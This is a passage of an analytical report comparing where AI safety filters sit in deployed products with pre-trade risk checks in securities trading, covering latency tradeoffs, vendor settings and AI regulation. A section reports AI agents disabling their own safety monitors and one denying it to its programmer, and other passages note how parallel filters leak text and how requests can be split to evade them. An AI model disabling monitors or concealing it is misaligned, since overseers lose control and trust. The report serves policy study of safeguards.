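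Wrong refusals are probably a more lasting reason than delay to weaken a filter. An operator can reduce them by raising the score at which the filter acts, which requires no engineering but saves no time. At Alfano and colleagues' stricter setting, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4 percent of harmless test sessions. At the looser setting, it caught 65 percent of harmful chunks and flagged only 1 percent of harmless sessions. Merrill Lynch made a similar choice with its limit of 5 million shares per order, which avoided interrupting legitimate business but made no order faster.

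An operator can also reduce the harm a wrong refusal does, even if wrong refusals stay as common. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can get in the way of harmless users and offers them an easy way to retry a prompt on a less capable model. A chemist whose prompt is refused can then get a weaker answer instead of none, and OpenAI has less reason to loosen the filter on its strongest models.

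## Where AI companies place filters in deployed products

Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI all let developers run a safety filter without making the user wait for it, and all four cite lower latency as the benefit. By default, Microsoft and Amazon hold text back until the filter has passed it. NVIDIA's software by default shows text before the filter has passed it, and OpenAI's starts the model before the check on the user's request has finished.

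Other companies use these four products to build their own chatbots and agents. Less is public about the filters in the AI companies' own chat services, but OpenAI has described some of its choices for ChatGPT. It gave speed as a reason for changing how it handled conversations with distressed users.

### What the faster settings offer

Microsoft's *Content streaming* covers Azure OpenAI, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and the AWS page covers Amazon Bedrock, a similar service. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* covers NeMo Guardrails, a library developers add to their applications. OpenAI's *Guardrails* covers the Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

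| Product | Default | Benefit of the faster setting | Stated risk | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Filter first | No delay from filtering | Users may see harmful text, because the alarm can come about 1,000 characters late | Any customer, through someone with permission to change its filter policies |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Filter first | No delay from filtering | Users may see inappropriate text until the scan finishes, and the filter can't mask sensitive information | Whoever writes the request to the model |
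| NeMo Guardrails | Text first, once the developer turns on streaming with output checks | The first token arrives sooner | The user has already received any text that the check then blocks | The developer, in a settings file |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (checks on user input) | Check and model start together | Lowest latency | The model may already have used tokens or run tools | The developer, in the agent's code |

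In Microsoft's example of a late alarm, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". By the time the filter for protected text stops the reply, the service has sent everything up to character 1,056, counting from the start of the prompt, but the filter has cleared only the first 65 characters. Microsoft recommends that developers remove such text from the screen, though the user may already have copied it.

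Microsoft guarantees that its filter will raise an alarm within a thousand characters, though many alarms may come sooner. A thousand characters is roughly 250 tokens, which a model writing 50 tokens a second produces in five seconds. Because the limit is in characters, not seconds, a faster model shouldn't expose more text, but Microsoft would have to speed up the filter to meet the guarantee.

Customers who choose the faster setting can also lose some legal protection. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over a model's output, but this promise might not cover text that the filter flags after it has been sent. The customer would then bear more of the loss from a failure, which gives it a reason to keep the slower setting. Microsoft's page lists no similar consequence for other kinds of harmful text.

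On Azure, the setting applies to a whole deployment and requires permission to change the filter policy, so a company can reserve the decision for its compliance staff. On Bedrock, the setting is a field in each request, so a programmer trying to speed up an application could change it with one line of code. A company that wanted to prevent this would need another safeguard, such as code review.

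AWS describes its slower mode as more accurate. That mode checks a reply before the user sees it, so it can also mask part of the reply, such as a phone number, and send the rest. Masking doesn't work in the faster mode, presumably because the number may already be on the user's screen.

### Chunk size and context

NVIDIA's library keeps developers from streaming unchecked text by accident. It returns an error if they have set up output checks and try to stream without turning on the checks' streaming mode. Once that mode is on, however, the library sends each 200-token chunk to the user before checking it. Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, to give context for sentences that span two chunks.

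For maximum safety, NVIDIA suggests checking output before showing it to the user, in chunks of 300 tokens with 75 carried over from one chunk to the next. If a model generates 50 tokens a second, the user would wait six seconds for the first chunk, plus the time for the check, before seeing any text. Chunks of 50 tokens would reduce the wait to about a second, plus the check, but would give the check less context.

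NVIDIA's suggested settings for low latency check the reply in chunks of 50 tokens, with 20 more carried over from the previous chunk, and show users the text before checking it. Each check covers at most 70 tokens of the reply, compared with 375 at the safest setting. An answer that drifts from pesticide toxicity to a synthesis route could look harmless in every 70-token window. A developer who chose these settings for speed would therefore weaken the check as well as delay it.

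Developers can save time without weakening the checks by running several at once, which NVIDIA's library also supports. If three checks take 30, 50 and 80 milliseconds, the chunk is delayed by 80 milliseconds instead of 160, provided there is enough computing power to run them together.

### Checks on what agents do

OpenAI's default of running checks in parallel applies to those on the user's request. In a chain of agents, these checks run only for the first agent, and checks on the output run only for the last. Developers can also attach a check to a tool that runs before the tool and can reject the call. These checks don't cover several of OpenAI's own tools, including ones that control a computer, run shell commands and edit files, but developers can instead require a person's approval for risky actions. OpenAI doesn't give latency as the reason for this gap.

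OpenAI advises developers of authorized cybersecurity agents, which could do serious damage, to check each sensitive action before it happens and to block the action if the review times out. This slows the agent, but its task can last minutes or hours, so waiting half a second before a command adds little to the total. Delay is more noticeable in a chat, where a person is watching the words appear.

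### Developers who wanted faster text

Some developers wanted a faster setting before Microsoft offered one. In May 2023, 陆 complained on Microsoft's support forum that text from Azure arrived in lines instead of streaming as it did from OpenAI's own service (*problem with streaming chat api*, 2023). Another developer answered that the content filter might be the cause and hoped for an option to disable it. Six people marked the answer as helpful.

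In November 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) said Microsoft's asynchronous filter was coming soon. It also introduced checks for protected text and for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so Microsoft was adding filters while making them less noticeable.

AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for developers, lists the asynchronous filter among the fixes that users have reported. The page's own solution is a function that smooths out how the text appears. This lets developers fix part of the complaint, that text arrives in lumps, without changing the filter.

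These developers resemble the trading firms that wanted naked access, but Microsoft didn't give them an equivalent, because its asynchronous filter still checks every reply. A forum thread and a help page are weak evidence of how many developers cared.

### Moving sensitive conversations to a faster model

A router reads each message and picks the model that will answer it. It isn't a filter, because it doesn't block anything. But if it sends risky conversations to a slower, more careful model, it works much like a cascade and adds delay to the critical path.

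By September 28, 2025, OpenAI was testing a router in ChatGPT that could switch models when a message touched on a sensitive or emotional subject. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that day that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations (Willison, 2025). He was responding to strong reactions from users of an older model, GPT-4o.

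Five days later, OpenAI began sending these messages to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, instead, unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress and respond to it better, and made the change "to more quickly provide helpful and beneficial responses".

OpenAI said the fast model did just as well as the reasoning model on such questions, but the notes include no test results, so readers can't verify this. Distressed users got equally good help sooner if the claim was right, but OpenAI gave up some safety for speed if the fast model was slightly worse. Either way, OpenAI itself named speed as a reason for changing a safety measure. In the five trading cases, only MF Global's chief executive did the same.

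On December 11, OpenAI went further and stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and on Go, its low-cost subscription, to reasoning models, whatever the subject. The company said in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it wanted "to maximize choice". These users could still select a reasoning model themselves.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report with a different explanation for the rollback. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the rollback as a way to save money. Both explanations could be true, because reasoning takes longer and costs more. The router had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1 percent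 to 7 percent.

OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who also have to wait for slow answers. This suggests that OpenAI removed it for other users because of cost, since subscriptions help pay for the computing. But subscribers may also ask harder questions and mind the wait less, so speed could still have been part of the reason.

The December change probably affected distressed users less than both articles suggest. The articles report that it ended the routing of these users to models better suited to help them, but OpenAI's notes indicate that the fast model had already taken over most of those conversations in October. OpenAI responded to the concern by saying that the newer GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests.

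The episode is also limited evidence about filters, because the delays are so different. A two-minute wait for a reasoning model is 1,200 times as long as the delay from a 100-millisecond filter. Someone who gives up on a chatbot after two minutes might not notice an extra tenth of a second.

### Fast modes and voice

OpenAI pays attention to how long users wait. In January 2026 it reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on each question at the Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. In February it slightly reduced the time at the Standard setting again. The Decoder also describes an "Answer now" button that ends the model's thinking early.

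These changes could affect safety even though they didn't involve a separate filter. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company's main reasoning models learn its safety policies and apply them through reasoning. A model with less time to think might therefore be worse at recognizing a harmful request. This is only a possibility, since OpenAI didn't mention safety when it announced the reductions.

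In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan with access to Ultrafast, a faster service for its GPT-6 Astra model. The plan also includes the largest usage allowance of the Pro plans, so its price doesn't reflect only what customers will pay for speed. In October the company released a new voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, and a feature that lets GPT-6 start answering while it is still thinking. The release notes for these products don't mention filters, but such notes rarely do, so the omission doesn't suggest that the filters are weaker.

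Filtering is harder when an application speaks its answers aloud or starts them before the model has finished thinking. An application can delete a harmful sentence from the screen, but it can't take back one it has spoken. A filter that waits for the complete answer would cancel the benefit of starting early.

### Filters that OpenAI kept or added

OpenAI has also accepted a large increase in computing for safety checks. It said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16 percent of all computing in some recent launches, which means it added up to about 19 percent to the computing used for everything else. Anthropic reported a similar increase, 23.7 percent, for its classifiers in 2025. OpenAI's figure may have fallen since, as Anthropic's did.

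An internal OpenAI model called Safety Reasoner does this work. It reads a written policy and reasons about whether a piece of content breaks it. OpenAI places it differently depending on the product:

- For images and for Sora 2, a video model, Safety Reasoner evaluates the output step by step and blocks unsafe material in real time.
- For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that.
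- In some circumstances, Safety Reasoner runs asynchronously, so the user gets a fast reply and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds something unsafe.

This is close to what the economic argument predicts, since OpenAI runs the slow check only on selected cases and sometimes runs it asynchronously, without delaying the response. OpenAI doesn't specify which conversations get the asynchronous check. Images and video also fit the prediction, because people already expect to wait for them and would hardly notice the added delay. But a harmful image can do its damage at a glance, which would be a reason to block it before anyone sees it, even if speed mattered a great deal.

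When OpenAI released open versions of Safety Reasoner for other developers, it recommended them for uses where a good, explainable judgment matters more than latency. It also acknowledged that they are slow and need a lot of computing power, which makes them hard to run on everything.

The amount of checking can also change after a launch. OpenAI often starts a new model with strict policies and devotes a lot of computing power to Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. If OpenAI later reduced that computing power, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether it had found the risk to be smaller or wanted to save money.

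Some of OpenAI's other decisions put safety ahead of convenience. After users reacted strongly to its safety router in September 2025, OpenAI kept the router and changed only which model received the messages. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In January 2026 it began predicting which users were under 18 and giving them extra safeguards. Adults it mistakes for minors have to verify their age with a selfie.

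Withdrawing an update or predicting a user's age adds little or no delay to a reply. These decisions show that OpenAI will sometimes inconvenience users for safety, but not whether it would accept a slower product. The computing power it uses for Safety Reasoner is better evidence, especially for images and video, where the check can delay the result.

### Agents that switched off their monitors

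Safety checks can fail for reasons unrelated to speed. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases, which OpenAI reported on October 20, 2026, in which the company's agents disabled or weakened the systems that monitored them. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off the security alerts while repairing a testing system. On October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra copied code from another project, removed its own monitor in the process, and then denied this to the programmer.

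OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The agent in the first case had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. If the alerts went to that app, switching them off could have been an overly literal way to obey.

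Neither of OpenAI's possible explanations involves latency. A faster monitor would probably have failed in the same way, because the agents could change the systems meant to watch them. In trading, the Market Access Rule is intended to prevent this by requiring brokers to keep exclusive control of their checks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes the disabled systems as internal, so the cases aren't evidence that the filters on customers' conversations failed.

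### What outsiders can verify

Microsoft, AWS and NVIDIA describe their faster settings in detail, but their documentation doesn't include how many customers use them, so readers can't tell from it how much text reaches users before a filter has checked it. For naked access, there were at least rough estimates of its share of trading.

Many developers never change the default setting, so it gives some indication of how deployed applications work. If most applications keep it, most of those on Azure and Bedrock hold text back until the filter has checked it, while most that stream through NeMo Guardrails with output checks show the text before it is checked. But the developers who care most about speed are also the most likely to change the setting, so the defaults may be a poor guide to the applications under the most pressure to be fast.

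The documentation is also better evidence of why vendors offer the faster settings than of why customers choose them. Vendors state openly that these settings reduce latency. A company that chooses one for its chatbot might want quicker replies, or it might be copying a fix from a help page without thinking about safety.

AI companies give some outside reviewers more access than the public gets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then updated its review to cover changes that hadn't yet appeared in the public version. The public therefore couldn't immediately compare METR's opinion with the text it assessed. The section dealt with the risk of models automating research and development, so the review provides little information about where Anthropic places its filters.

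Outsiders could investigate where filters sit by sending a chatbot requests that trip a filter but aren't dangerous, such as requests for song lyrics, and recording whether any text appears before the reply stops. Text that appears and then vanishes would suggest a parallel filter. If no text appears, a filter may have blocked the reply before it was displayed, or the model itself may have refused.

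## How far the trading record carries over to AI filters

The Market Access Rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. As of December 2026, none of the main US and EU rules for advanced AI models requires a company to check a reply before the user sees it. They mostly require companies to assess risks, publish plans for reducing them and report serious incidents. A company could therefore send replies without waiting for the filter and often still comply.

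### What the AI rules require

The table compares the Market Access Rule's main requirements with five sets of AI rules. The EU code and the White House accord are voluntary.

| Rule | Check before release | Who controls the check | Regular review | Executive certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | Yes | The broker alone | At least yearly | Yes, yearly |
| EU code of practice | Filtering is one suggested safeguard; no timing given | The developer, with named people responsible for risk | At least every 12 months | No |
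| California SB 53 | No | The developer, under its own governance practices | At least yearly | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer, under its own safety plan | No outside audit | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | The developer, under its own framework | Yearly, with an outside audit from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Monitoring of deployed models; no timing given | The developer, with an internal team and a board committee | Outside auditor, with no date for finishing | No |

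The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can comply by following the code or in another way, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026. According to the Commission, only a small number of companies need the code's safety chapter.

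The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to requiring filters. Its examples of suitable safeguards include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs or outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting who can use it. Safeguards must also withstand jailbreaks. A parallel filter might fail to meet that requirement if attackers could reliably read something dangerous before the filter reacted, but the code doesn't specify how fast a filter must be.

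Other parts of the code make it harder to weaken a filter quietly. A developer must describe all its safeguards and their limitations to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The developer must also reassess its plan for managing risk every 12 months, or sooner if a safeguard has become much less effective. One accepted way to divide responsibility is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't run research or product development. This separates the person monitoring the risks from the people who want a faster product, much as the Market Access Rule keeps customers from controlling their own limits.

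However, the chapter covers models and doesn't bind a company that builds an application, such as a chatbot, on someone else's model. The model's developer has to consider what software the model may end up in, but on Azure and Bedrock, the company building the application chooses between a blocking filter and a parallel one.

California's SB 53 lets large developers set many of their own safety rules. The statute, available as Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a company promised in its framework to filter every reply before display, it would have to do so. It could drop the promise, but it would have to publish this material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A company that promised only suitable safeguards would have far more freedom. Stanford Law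 School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law a limited regime and questions whether disclosure is enough.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours, but the final version omits a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the law gives a new state office the power to make rules, so more detailed requirements could follow after it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

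Illinois added the audits that New York left out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models and must explain each way the developer has departed from the law. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent verification with earlier laws that relied on developers' own documents. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. If the framework doesn't promise a blocking filter, the auditor may have no reason to report that one is missing.

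The state laws also cover only catastrophic risks. In California and Illinois, that means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A filter against weapons recipes falls within that scope, but one for self-harm or song lyrics probably doesn't.

The White House accord, signed on September 29, 2026, has a broader set of supervisors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that verifies the controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to have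 minimum internal standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027.

Those standards could specify where a filter belongs, but each company writes its own. President Trump called the accord morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as "police yourselves". The SEC rejected a similar arrangement in 2010, when it stopped brokers from relying on customers' assurances that the customers had their own checks. Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services let customers choose a parallel filter, aren't among the six signatories.

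None of the five sets of rules makes a chief executive certify that the safeguards work. California comes closest by prohibiting materially false statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. Anthropic has proposed transparency rules under which companies would certify their own compliance. Under a federal bill that the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) published in July, licensed outside bodies would assess developers' frameworks and risk monitoring, but the bill isn't law. Certification doesn't slow replies, so speed is no reason to oppose it. But it doesn't guarantee that safeguards work, since Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate a few months before the firm's router failed.

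### Losing a race and losing a user

For a trading firm, the first microseconds of delay lose the most races. In the London race data, a delay of 3.8 microseconds reduced a firm's wins by 10 percent, or about 2.6 percent per microsecond. Between 46 and 121 microseconds, each extra microsecond took away only about 0.3 percent. Saving a microsecond therefore wins back more races as the check gets faster, which gives firms the strongest incentive to remove the last few microseconds.

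Chatbot users probably respond in the opposite way. Few people notice the first 20 milliseconds, and users start to leave only when the wait becomes annoying. If so, the pressure to speed up a filter should fade once it is fast enough. A company would have a good reason to cut the delay from two seconds to 200 milliseconds, but little reason to cut it from 20 milliseconds to zero.

It's hard to know where that point lies, because the evidence that ChatGPT users dislike waiting comes from reasoning models, which can take minutes to answer.

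Some AI products could still become races between suppliers. If a developer's software sent each request to several suppliers and used the first reply, a supplier that was ten milliseconds late would lose the request. Short delays also add up when an agent calls a model many times. A filter that adds 100 milliseconds to each of 200 calls makes the task 20 seconds longer, which matters more in a one-minute task than in a one-hour task.

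### Counting shares and judging text

A limit on order size compares two numbers, so a trader can't get an oversized order past it by wording the order differently. A language filter has to judge meaning, so it will miss some harmful replies and block some harmless ones, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through.

Fixed limits can also cause false alarms. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) shows this in a simulated market where language models trade shares. One hard limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 percent of a full position, which kept the agents from making a price shock worse. Another control also reacted to price movements in calm markets. In a run with 400 agents using Google's Gemini, it halted the group 2.4 times an hour, or 1.5 times with the threshold at five standard deviations.

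These controls cut the Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour from 9.8 percent of their holdings to 4.1 percent. With a 600-share cap, trading returned to 9.8 percent, while the fall in prices under the hard limits changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Better settings restored most of the lost trading with little loss of protection, which the researchers knew only because they had measured both. A company trying to reduce complaints about its filter might move the threshold and measure only the complaints, and so not learn how much protection it had lost.

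Fixed limits are also easier to inspect than AI filters. An inspector could tell that Merrill Lynch's limit was too high just by comparing it with the stock's normal trading volume. A filter threshold of 0.7 doesn't show how strict the filter is, so an inspector would have to run the filter on many harmful and harmless examples, and repeat this after each update. An AI company is therefore less likely than a broker to be caught loosening a check.

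The comparison with trading is much closer when an AI agent takes actions instead of writing text. An operator can cap how much money the agent spends, how many files it deletes or how many emails it sends in an hour. These caps work like the size and message-rate limits on trading orders, and a computer can apply them almost instantly.

### One gateway or many products

Regulators can put a check at an exchange, where traders can't easily avoid it. AI replies don't pass through a common gateway. Each company can run filters on its own servers, and a user who finds one chatbot too slow or too strict can open another.

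Cloud services are the nearest equivalent. If Microsoft required blocking filters for everyone on Azure OpenAI, its customers couldn't gain an edge over each other by turning them off. They could still lose business to companies that use another cloud service or run openly available models on their own computers. A law that applied to all of them would help, but regulators would struggle to enforce it against someone running a model privately.

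The trading rule's 2011 credit checks seem to have made trading cheaper for investors by slowing firms that profited from outdated prices. That benefit doesn't carry over to AI filters, because one chatbot user gains nothing when another user's reply arrives later. A requirement for blocking filters would therefore have to be justified solely by the harm it prevented.

The delay for each user could be small, however. A filter that added 100 milliseconds to each of ten messages a day would make a user wait about six extra minutes over a year.

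### What can be undone

Exchanges can cancel some erroneous trades, but an AI company that deletes text from a screen can't make the reader forget it or take back a saved copy. A user might also request a long document in parts and save what appeared each time before a parallel filter reacted, unless the company noticed the pattern and closed the account.

In another respect, a late filter can be less dangerous than a late trading check. A runaway algorithm does its damage as it trades, whereas much harmful text causes damage only if a person uses it. Someone who obtains part of a weapons recipe still needs materials and time, so a late alert could help the company or the police stop them. A late alert helps much less when a distressed user has already read a reply encouraging self-harm.

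The case for holding text back therefore depends on how much harm the text could do before a filter stops it. A parallel filter may be good enough for song lyrics, where a few extra lines do little damage. A blocking filter is easier to justify for a short reply that could hurt the reader immediately, or for information so dangerous that even a fragment would help an attacker.

An agent's actions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but may be unable to recover a payment. OpenAI's advice to check an agent's sensitive actions beforehand makes most sense for the irreversible ones.

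### Who pays for a failure

A trading loss usually appears in someone's account within hours, and the broker must cover any losses the customer can't pay. Harm from a chatbot's reply may not appear until months later, and the victim may be unable to prove that the reply contributed to it.

State penalties do little to change this. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York lowered its maximums to the same amounts, from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under these laws, large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

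Suppose a filter costs such a company $5 million a year in lost customers, and dropping it creates a 2 percent chance each year of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $20,000 a year, far too little to make the company keep the filter. The state would also have to show that the company had broken the law, and dropping a filter the company never promised in its framework might not be a violation.

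The Illinois law creates no private right of action, so victims can't sue under it (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). They may be able to sue under other laws, and a large judgment or a public scandal could cost the company much more than the penalty. In the earlier model, these possibilities determine how much of the loss the company bears.

Large AI developers can pay for more of the harm than a thinly capitalized trading firm could. A start-up that builds a chatbot on someone else's model often can't, yet it may choose the filter's settings. It would then control the check while having little to lose from the damage. The Market Access Rule avoided this problem by putting the broker in charge. The AI rules mostly place their duties on the model's developer and don't restrict the start-up's choice of settings.

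### Published comparisons and the main objection

Most writers who draw on trading controls write about AI systems that trade. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, cites the SEC's market access controls and recommends that trading agents have explicit risk budgets, independent monitoring and records that investigators can follow. *Agentic Trading* (2026) argues that limits and kill switches should sit outside the model's own reasoning. It finds that researchers often mention such safeguards in passing but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce.

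The advice to keep safeguards outside the model also applies to agents that don't trade, such as those at OpenAI that switched off their own monitors.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites a 2017 argument by Aldridge and Krawciw that microsecond trading had outpaced periodic risk management, so firms needed to monitor risk as fast as they traded. The same argument suggests a weakness in AI laws that depend on annual reviews, because a programmer can change a filter's mode in minutes and a reviewer might not notice for a year. The Market Access Rule has an annual review too, but it also requires a check on each order.

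The best objection to the comparison is that trading controls work because they don't require any understanding of content. The limits in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* apply to prices and positions, which a broker can observe, and not to the text that the model reads. A filter for dangerous chemistry has no equivalent number to check, so evidence about size limits might be a poor guide to filters that interpret language.

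This is a sound objection to using the trading record to predict a filter's accuracy, but most of the trading evidence is about what firms did with checks that could have worked. They left some checks off their fastest strategies, set other limits too high and failed to test them. Those choices depended on delay, effort, lost business and who would bear the loss, all of which also affect a company that runs a classifier. Knight needed a second person to review its software installation, and would have needed one for a language filter too. The classifier's errors give the company another reason to weaken it, because every wrong refusal can annoy a customer.

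FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, argues that existing controls, including real-time checks on algorithmic trading, already manage many of the risks of AI in trading. It recommends monitoring what a model does instead of trying to explain its inner workings. Pre-trade checks treat algorithms the same way. But it accepts that the scale or novelty of an AI system could outpace specific guardrails, so firms must keep them up to date.

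*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* describes research suggesting that trading programs that learn by trial and error can sustain collusive profits without any agreement or communication. Every order could pass its size and price checks while the programs together harmed the market. Similarly, a filter that judges one conversation at a time could miss a harmful request that a user splits among several harmless-looking conversations.

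### Four predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the trading record and from the differences between the two industries. They aren't findings about AI companies.

| Prediction | Conditions | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters move to parallel mode first in the fastest products | Customers notice the filter's delay, and no law or contract requires blocking | Companies keep blocking filters in fast products but move them to parallel mode in slow ones |
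| Companies loosen thresholds more often than they remove filters | Wrong refusals cost more business than delay does | Audits find more filters removed than loosened |
| Cheaper filters relieve the pressure only for simple checks | Difficult cases still need a slow model or a long history | Cheap filters match slow ones on long conversations and complex tasks |
| Most failures come from untested settings | The failure is an accident, without a determined attacker | Most investigations find that the filter had worked as tested, or that someone had knowingly removed it for speed |

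The move to parallel filters should be easiest to detect where a company sells the same model at two speeds. A researcher could ask both versions for song lyrics. If only the faster one showed some text before the filter stopped the reply, that would support the prediction.

There are reasons to doubt that the trading record carries over to AI filters. When a filter runs in parallel, a faster model shows more text before the filter reacts, so a company that gave enough weight to the harm would still make its fastest products wait for the filter before showing text. Voice products are a particularly good test of this, because users expect a quick answer and the company can't retract what has been spoken.

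Loosened thresholds are harder to observe. A researcher could send the same set of prompts every month, some harmful and some borderline but harmless. If the filter starts refusing fewer of the harmless prompts and still catches the harmful ones, it has probably improved. If it also catches fewer harmful prompts, the company has probably loosened it. The main model's refusals would complicate the test because an outsider often can't distinguish them from the filter's, but an auditor with access to the filter's scores could tell them apart.

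The prediction about filters that use little compute rests on weaker evidence. In trading, simple checks became extremely fast, but adding up a customer's exposure across exchanges still took time. Similarly, Google's probe matched a full language model on short attacks but did worse on those that took several turns. But Reflection AI's probe did about as well as a large language model at identifying harmful agent sessions, which is some evidence that low-compute filters can handle complex cases. Messages between exchanges can't travel faster than light, but no similar limit prevents a probe from becoming more accurate.

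Untested settings, such as MF Global's position limit and Knight's old code, caused or worsened several trading failures. At least one AI filter has failed similarly, when an implementation error let Anthropic's system keep sending text after its classifier had flagged a reply. But people also attack AI filters deliberately, which was rare in the trading cases. Successful jailbreaks could easily outnumber accidents, so a fair test would count the two separately.

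Better evidence may come from incident reports and audits. Developers that follow the EU code must give regulators a root cause analysis of each serious incident, including any failure or circumvention of their safeguards, and file a final report within 60 days. Those reports may stay confidential, but the Illinois audits will be partly public. If 15 of the first 20 well-documented accidents involved filters running exactly as their developers had tested them, the prediction about untested settings would be wrong.
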